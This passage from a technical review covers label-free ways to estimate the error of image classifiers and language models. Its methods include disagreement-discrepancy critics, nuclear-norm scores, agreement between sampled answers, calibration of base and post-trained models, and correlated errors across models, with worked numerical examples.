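This differs from the result for networks trained from scratch on familiar data, where separate training data produced the most disagreement. Brief training may explain the difference, because a linear head trained to a unique best solution would no longer depend on its random starting point, but one trained for a short time still does in part. The paper offers no theory. It also finds that the source of randomness matters less when training changes all the weights.

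An ensemble can also combine copies of different foundation models. Language models from several families, with up to 7 billion parameters, fell on the same lines for question answering and for judging pairs of sentences. On questions about Reddit posts, ALine-D had an average error of 3.6%, compared with 19.1% for thresholded confidence and 26.6% for plain agreement. On ImageNet-V2, thresholded confidence had a lower error than ALine-D, 3.0% compared with 8.4%.

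These comparisons exclude shifts where agreement had an R² of 0.95 or less. The method also failed for pretrained models used without fine-tuning.

### A critic trained to disagree

Disagreement between two networks does not reveal mistakes they both make by relying on the same misleading cue. In *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) therefore train a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the first on the old data and disagree with it as much as possible on the new data. This gives an upper limit on the error instead of a direct estimate.

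Let h be the classifier and c the critic. Their disagreement discrepancy is

Δ(h, c) = Dis_new(h, c) − Dis_old(h, c)

If we treat the true labels as the answers of another classifier, y*, the new error of h is exactly its old error plus Δ(h, y*). We cannot measure Δ(h, y*) without labels. But nobody chose the true labels to make h look bad, whereas the critic's training does exactly that. Rosenfeld and Garg assume that the critic succeeds at least as well as the truth, so that Δ(h, c) ≥ Δ(h, y*). Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

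TestErr_new(h) ≤ TestErr_old(h) + Δ(h, c) + √[(n_old + 4n_new) ln(1/δ) / (2 n_old n_new)]

The first two terms on the right are measured on n_old labelled old inputs and n_new unlabelled new ones, and the last allows for sampling error. Suppose h is wrong on 10% of the old inputs, and the critic disagrees with it on 4% of the old inputs and 34% of the new ones. The discrepancy is 0.30. With 10,000 inputs of each kind and δ = 0.01, the sampling term is 0.034, so the new error is at most 43.4%.

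The critic is a linear classifier that uses either the activity of the network's last hidden layer or just its K class scores. It is kept linear because a critic that could represent any function might agree with h on every old input and disagree on every new one, which would always give a useless limit. A linear critic represents only labelling rules that are simple in terms of what the network has learned, so the assumption may fail if the true rule is much more complicated or depends on features the network never learned.

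Rosenfeld and Garg tested the method on 11 image datasets. The table covers networks trained without domain-adversarial methods (described below) and also shows how often each method's predicted error was at least as high as the true error:

| Method | Average error of the estimate, in points | Shifts on which the predicted error was high enough |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.6 | 12% |
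| Thresholded confidence | 6.7 | 30% |
| Critic using the last hidden layer | 28.1 | 100% |
| Critic using class scores | 15.0 | 99% |
| Critic using class scores, without the sampling term | 8.3 | 76% |

Thresholded confidence was closer to the true error on average but underestimated it on 70% of the shifts. Someone deciding whether a classifier is safe to use may prefer a limit that is 15 points too high to an estimate that is usually too low. Some of that excess comes from the sampling term. A few test sets had only 68 images, which adds about 19 points to the limit even with 10,000 old inputs.

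The method is predictably less reliable for networks trained with domain-adversarial training, which makes a network's internal features as similar as possible on old and new data. When a critic has a large discrepancy, its disagreements with h distinguish old data from new, so this training also suppresses the discrepancy, even when the error is high. For these networks, the limit computed from class scores was at least as high as the true error on only 75% of shifts.

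Researchers cannot train the critic to maximize a count of disagreements directly, because small changes in its weights usually leave the count unchanged. They minimize a smooth loss instead. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, prove that minimizing Rosenfeld and Garg's loss, or a similar one from another group, can fail to maximize the discrepancy even with unlimited data and an unrestricted critic.

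To maximize the discrepancy, the critic should disagree at every input that is more common in the new data than in the old. But under Rosenfeld and Garg's loss, in the form that Marchant and colleagues analyse, the best critic for K classes disagrees only at inputs that are more than 2(K − 1)/K times as common in the new data. This ratio is 1 for two classes, as it should be, but 1.8 for ten, so the ten-class critic disagrees too rarely and gives a limit that is too low.

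Marchant and colleagues designed a loss without this fault, and training with it gave a larger discrepancy in almost 80% of their tests. The critics used in practice are linear, so the proof does not mean that the earlier limits were wrong. Those limits held on nearly all the shifts in the table. But a user who wants a cautious limit should prefer the loss that gives more disagreement.

### Combining confidence with the spread of predictions

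A classifier that sees unfamiliar images sometimes assigns most of them to a few classes with high confidence. Average confidence does not reveal this failure, but the distribution of predicted labels can. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (Deng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) compares 12 scores that measure confidence, the spread of predictions over the classes, or both.

The nuclear norm was the best score overall. To compute it, the softmax outputs for n inputs are arranged in a table with n rows and K columns. The score is the sum of the table's singular values, which measure how much it varies in independent directions, divided by √(Kn) if n is at least K. With ten classes, the score is 1 if the network is certain of every label and predicts all classes equally often, 0.32 if it is certain that every input belongs to the same class, and 0.1 if it gives every class a probability of 0.1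 for every input.

Deng and colleagues first tested how well each score tracked one network's accuracy across many test sets. The average R² was 0.98 for the nuclear norm, 0.89 for thresholded confidence and 0.86 for average confidence. The difference was largest for ConvNeXt, which is underconfident on clean ImageNet images. Its R² on distorted ones was 0.97 with the nuclear norm and 0.41 with thresholded confidence.

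They also ranked different networks on a single test set. On ImageNet shifts, thresholded confidence and the nuclear norm both had an average rank correlation of 0.94. On tissue slides from Camelyon17, the correlation was 0.11 for thresholded confidence and 0.77 for the nuclear norm. None of the 12 scores compares the predictions of separately trained networks, so the study does not show whether the nuclear norm is better than agreement-on-the-line.

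Even a score that correlates highly with accuracy must also be converted into an estimate of error. Turning a nuclear norm of 0.6 into an accuracy, for example, requires fitting a line to test sets with known accuracy, such as artificially distorted copies of labelled images. Deng and colleagues found that several real test sets lay close to lines fitted this way. Garg and colleagues had less success with difference of confidences. They fitted a line on familiar subgroups of living things and applied it to new subgroups, which reduced the average estimation error from 24.4 to 13.3 points. Thresholded confidence had an error of 10.2 points without fitting a line.

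Spread is misleading when some classes really are more common than others. If 99% of patients are healthy, a perfect and fully confident two-class classifier has a nuclear norm of only 0.77. In tests on distorted ImageNet images, the nuclear norm became less reliable when the rarest class was less than 0.4 times as common as the most common one. Average confidence tracked accuracy at every level of imbalance.

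## Language models: repeated answers and disagreement between models

A language model usually writes an answer by drawing each token (a word or part of one) at random from the probabilities it computes, so it can answer the same question differently on different tries. If the distribution of these answers is calibrated, two answers to the same question differ, on average, as often as a single answer is wrong. The rate of disagreement then gives an estimate of the model's error rate without labels or training a second model. Models trained only to predict text often have roughly calibrated answers, but the models people normally use are less reliably calibrated.

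### Two answers to the same question

The theorem on disagreement also applies to a single model whose outputs are random draws. For a language model, the classes are the meanings of its answers, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" belong to the same class. Let q_k(x) be the probability that a sampled answer to question x has meaning k. These probabilities replace the vote shares.

Suppose three different answers to a question have shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Two sampled answers match with probability 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.54, so they differ 46% of the time. If the shares are calibrated, over many such questions the most common answer is correct 70% of the time, the second 20% and the third 10%. A sampled answer is right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.54, so the error rate is also 46%. Sampling many answers and keeping the most common one would reduce the error rate to 30%.

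Grouping and grading have to use the same standard for whether two answers match. If the grader accepts every phrasing of "Paris" but the grouping treats two phrasings as different answers, disagreement rises without any change in the error rate.

### Sampling temperature

Users can often set the temperature, which divides the token scores before the softmax. Temperature scaling leaves an image classifier's disagreement rate unchanged, but a language model's answers are random draws, so temperature changes how often they differ. For answers of a single token, a temperature of T raises each share to the power 1/T and then rescales the shares to sum to 1. If the correct answers keep their frequencies of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the example becomes:

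| Temperature | Answer shares | Disagreement rate | Error of a sampled answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.91, 0.07, 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.52, 0.28, 0.20 | 0.61 | 0.56 |

Disagreement changes faster than error, so the two match at only one temperature in this example. For longer answers, temperature affects every token, so there is no such simple formula for the new shares.

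The temperature that gives the best calibration differs between models. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) tested four language models that answer questions about the internal activity of a network, and used the share of the most common answer as their confidence. The best temperature ranged from 1.0 for Qwen3-8B to 2.0 for Qwen3.6-27B. Choosing the temperature at which average agreement equals accuracy on five labelled examples came close to the best results. Because this rule fits agreement to accuracy, it needs labels, though very few.

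### Base models

A base model is trained only to predict the next token of existing text. Companies then usually post-train it to follow instructions, often by rewarding answers that people prefer. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) cites OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 technical report as evidence that base models' next-token probabilities are typically calibrated and that post-training often harms calibration on multiple-choice questions. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that, on medical licensing questions, answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, compared with 55% for GPT-3.5 at a similar probability.

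Those results concern the probability of a single token, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option. Nakkiran and colleagues instead measured calibration over the meanings of answers. They asked models up to 10,000 questions from each of four collections, two of mathematics problems and two of factual questions. For each question they sampled 50 answers at temperature 1, grouped them by meaning, and compared the share of answers in the largest group with how often that group's answer was right. They ran more than 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

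Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a word or in a full sentence. Small models did about as well as large ones. Base models that wrote out their reasoning first (chain of thought) were poorly calibrated on mathematics, where they tended to be underconfident. On grade-school problems, the most common answer was almost always right, but its share of the repeated answers was often much lower than its accuracy, so disagreement would overestimate error there.

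Nakkiran and colleagues explain the pattern by extending the argument of Błasiok and colleagues that training corrects miscalibration when the correction is easy to learn. A language model writes one token at a time, so to lower its confidence in an answer, it would have to adjust the probabilities of its first tokens according to the final answer they lead to. Training can make this correction only if the distribution of final answers is easy to predict from the question alone. This is plausible for a question about a capital city, but much less so for a problem that takes a page of working.

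Nakkiran and colleagues tested this by training small add-ons to five base models to predict each model's own answer distribution from the question. The models were better calibrated in the settings where this prediction was easier. The test needs no correct answers because it compares a model only with itself, so it partly answers Kirsch and Gal's objection that checking calibration requires labels. It is still a rule of thumb for models trained with the log loss on data like the test data, and the add-on experiment used only one collection of grade-school mathematics problems. Nakkiran and colleagues would not expect calibration on questions chosen because people commonly get them wrong.

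Their experiments also measure only top-label calibration, while the theorem requires class-aggregated calibration. The difference may be small in practice. In the example with shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, suppose we know only that the top answer is right 70% of the time. The error rate then ranges from 0.45, if the second answer is correct in all the remaining cases, to 0.51, if the model never gives the correct answer in those cases. The disagreement rate is 0.46 either way, so top-label calibration alone would keep the estimate within five percentage points of the error rate here.

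### Post-trained models

Post-training does not always harm calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues found that the base version of Mistral-7B and a version trained to imitate good responses were better calibrated than a version also trained on comparisons between preferred and rejected responses. Imitation training uses a proper loss, but preference training does not. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) measured an ECE of 0.212 for GPT-4o and 0.252 for a Llama-3.1-8B model trained by both imitation and preferences. Using a base model as a reference reduced these to 0.070 and 0.054 without labels.

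Raising the temperature may not be enough to correct an overconfident model. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) found that models often put almost all of the probability on one token. The differences between the other options' scores were then mostly noise, so the more varied samples produced at a higher temperature would be of little use for identifying doubtful answers.

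*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) has the most useful figures for checking the equality. Ding analysed 265,000 answers that members of a graduate computer science class collected by sampling OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models 50 times per question at temperature 1. One of the two tests was GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options. Ding also ran a smaller test of Anthropic's Claude models, with ten answers to each of 48 GPQA questions.

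Ding reports how large a share the most common answer had and how often it was right, not the rate at which pairs of answers differed. But those two figures limit both the disagreement rate and the error rate. For GPT-4.1, the most common answer had an average share of 0.89. Two answers match at least whenever both are the most common one, so they can differ at most about 1 − 0.89² = 21% of the time. The most common answer was right on 48% of questions, and a sampled answer departs from it only 11% of the time on average. A sampled answer can therefore be right at most 59% of the time, which puts the error rate at 41% or more. The same calculation for four cases gives:

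| Model on GPQA | Share of the most common answer | Its accuracy | Highest possible disagreement | Lowest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.21 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, chain of thought | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.36 |

The disagreement rate clearly does not equal the error rate for GPT-4.1 or Claude Opus 4.7. It was at most about half the error rate for GPT-4.1, and at most about a third for Opus. The figures for GPT-4.1 mini are compatible with equality. The Opus result is rougher because the sample was small and Ding could not control the temperature. Some GPQA questions also appear to be ambiguous or mislabelled, which would inflate the error rates.

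Part of the agreement comes from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled them, GPT-4.1 kept the same most common answer across orders on only 56% of questions, and the mini model on 35%. Shuffling the options before each sample would therefore reveal some disagreement that repeated sampling misses. It can also change the error rate, since the mini model's accuracy fell from 0.50 to 0.29 on the shuffled questions.

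### Models that reason before answering

Many recent models write a long chain of reasoning before each answer. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, isolated the effect of this reasoning with two Qwen3 models that can switch it on or off without a change in weights. Each model answered every question eight times, on five collections of mathematics and science questions. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match when reasoning was on. For the 32-billion-parameter model on the MATH-500 problems, the probability of a match rose from 0.30 to 0.49. The pattern also held on questions that both modes often got wrong, so it was not only a result of the reasoning mode failing on harder questions.

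To see what this does to disagreement, let w be the chance that an answer to some question is wrong, and c the chance that two wrong answers coincide. The two answers differ with probability

2w(1 − w) + w²(1 − c)

If w is 0.6, raising c from 0.30 to 0.49 lowers disagreement from 0.73 to 0.66 and leaves the error at 0.6. Disagreement is lower than error when w is above 1/(1 + c), which falls from 0.77 to 0.67. Reasoning also makes questions with high w rarer. Althoubi found that the share of questions on which fewer than half of the answers were right was 2.7 times smaller with reasoning on. These two effects shift average disagreement in opposite directions relative to average error, and their net effect on the equality is unknown.

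Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, sample two answers to each unlabelled question, record whether the answers match, and train a small model to predict a match from the first answer alone. They use its prediction as the confidence in the first answer. They divide the calibration error into two parts. The first is the error in predicting self-consistency, the chance that a second answer matches the first. Unlabelled questions are enough to make this part small. The second is the gap between self-consistency and the chance of being right, which can only be measured with labels. If that gap is zero at every level of self-consistency, the answer shares meet the theorem's condition, class-aggregated calibration, and the equality follows.

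Across nine reasoning models with up to 14 billion parameters and five tasks, Zollo and colleagues found that self-consistency tracked accuracy and that their method substantially improved calibration. This is encouraging, but self-consistency can rise with accuracy without being equal to it. They also sampled the first and second answers at slightly different temperatures, 0.6 and 0.7.

No published study appears to test the equality directly on current language models by measuring both how often two sampled answers differ and how often a single answer is wrong. The bounds from Ding's figures are the closest substitute, but GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025.

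### Confidence stated in words

A model can also be prompted for its confidence, but the figure it generates, such as "90%", need not match the share of its samples that give the same answer. It could generate "90%" every time while giving a different answer on each try. The theorem concerns the answer shares, so good calibration of stated confidence would not make disagreement equal to error.

Ding compared the share of the most common answer with the model's stated confidence on 50 GPQA questions, using GPT-4.1 mini. The ECE was 0.30 for the answer share and 0.32 for stated confidence, but the software could read a stated confidence for only 39 questions. The rank correlation with correctness was 0.31 for the answer share and 0.21 for stated confidence, with wide margins of error. The ECE fell to 0.13 when these two measures were combined with a third, the probability the model gives to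 "True" when asked whether its answer is correct. On competition mathematics, the stated confidence was readable for only three of 50 questions and was nearly always about 0.92, although the model got most of the problems wrong.

### Pairs of different models

Comparing two different models might reveal mistakes that one model repeats every time. The theorem does not cover such pairs, because the models are not independent draws from one distribution. Let e₁ and e₂ be their error rates, b the share of questions that both get wrong, and s the share of those on which their wrong answers match. Then

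disagreement rate = e₁ + e₂ − (1 + s)b

This equals the average of the two error rates only if b is that average divided by 1 + s, so the models' mistakes must overlap to some extent. Disagreement overestimates the average error if the mistakes overlap too little and underestimates it if they overlap too much.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured s, the rate at which two models that are both wrong choose the same wrong answer, on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, s averaged 60%, compared with 33% if the models had picked among the wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on the other, whose questions mostly have ten options, s averaged 42%, compared with 13% for random picks. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more wrong answers in common, and so did more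 accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

If s is 0.6, the equality holds only when b is 62.5% of the average error rate. Some pairs of models share far more of their errors than this. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 were both wrong on about 22% of the questions, and gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. They agreed even more often across all the questions, so their disagreement rate would give an estimated error rate near zero. Kim and colleagues know of no public explanation for the similarity.

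Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that adjusts for accuracy. They start from the observed agreement, the chance that answers drawn from the two models' probabilities match, and subtract the agreement expected from two independent models of the same accuracy:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

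Independent models score 0 and models that always agree score 1. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group that came from other developers. The more accurate models scored higher, which means their mistakes were more alike.

For disagreement to equal error, models must become more similar as their accuracy rises, so the trend toward greater similarity does not show that disagreement has become a worse estimate of error. Two independent models that each answer 70% of four-option questions correctly would agree on 0.7² + 0.3²/3 = 52% of them. For their disagreement to equal their 30% error rate, they would have to agree on 70%, which requires a κ of 0.38. At 90% accuracy, the required κ is 0.46. The trend would make disagreement misleading only if κ rose faster than this.

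When two models differ in accuracy, their disagreement rate also cannot match both error rates. For example, if models with error rates of 10% and 30% are both wrong on 8% of questions, and s is 0.6, they disagree on 27%. Kim and colleagues found a related effect when they used one model's answers to grade the others. This method overstated the accuracy of models less accurate than the grader, especially those from the same company, and understated the accuracy of models more accurate than the grader.

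### Ranking answers and estimating an error rate

Disagreement between models can help find wrong answers even when it misestimates the error rate. Ranking answers by risk only requires that models disagree more on wrong answers than on right ones. For example, halving every disagreement score would halve the estimated error rate but leave the ranking unchanged.

Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, rank answers without having the second model write one of its own. The second model reads the question and the first model's answer, and computes how probable it finds each token. If the answer has n tokens with probabilities p₁, …, p_n, its score is

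exp(−(log p₁ + … + log p_n)/n)

A high score means the second model gives the answer a low probability. In the paper's example, the first model answers that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942, and the second gives that year a low probability.

They tested this on pairs drawn from seven models with 270 million to 8 billion parameters, and measured the probability that a wrong answer scores higher than a right one, which would be 0.5 by chance. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, this probability averaged 0.73, against 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. Checking whether the second model gives the same answer takes more computing but worked much better on grade-school mathematics, with 0.90 against 0.62. All such methods fail when both models make the same mistakes. For one pair with nearly equal accuracy on trivia questions, the score did worse than chance, at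 0.42. None of these figures is an estimate of how often a model is wrong overall.

Disagreement can also rank whole tasks by difficulty. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) asked three models from 2026 to infer people's ethnicity from their names in eight settings. Across these settings, the rank correlation between the models' agreement and their accuracy was 0.98. A researcher could use agreement to decide which populations are worth studying with this method, but would still need labels to measure accuracy in a new setting.

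Some disagreement between models comes from ambiguity in the texts they are given rather than gaps in what they have learned. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 13 models with human readers who sorted texts into categories. The models agreed with a human reader about 89% of the time on clear texts and 66% on ambiguous ones. They also disagreed with each other much more on texts that divided the humans, so disagreement between models and error against human labels both increase on such texts.

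But models can also agree with each other more than they agree with people. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models diagnosed why students were struggling in 100 excerpts from mathematics tutoring. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored 0.76 to 0.78 with each other, but only 0.52 to 0.60 with the settled human judgement. If chance agreement was similar in both comparisons, the models disagreed with each other only about half as often as they were wrong.
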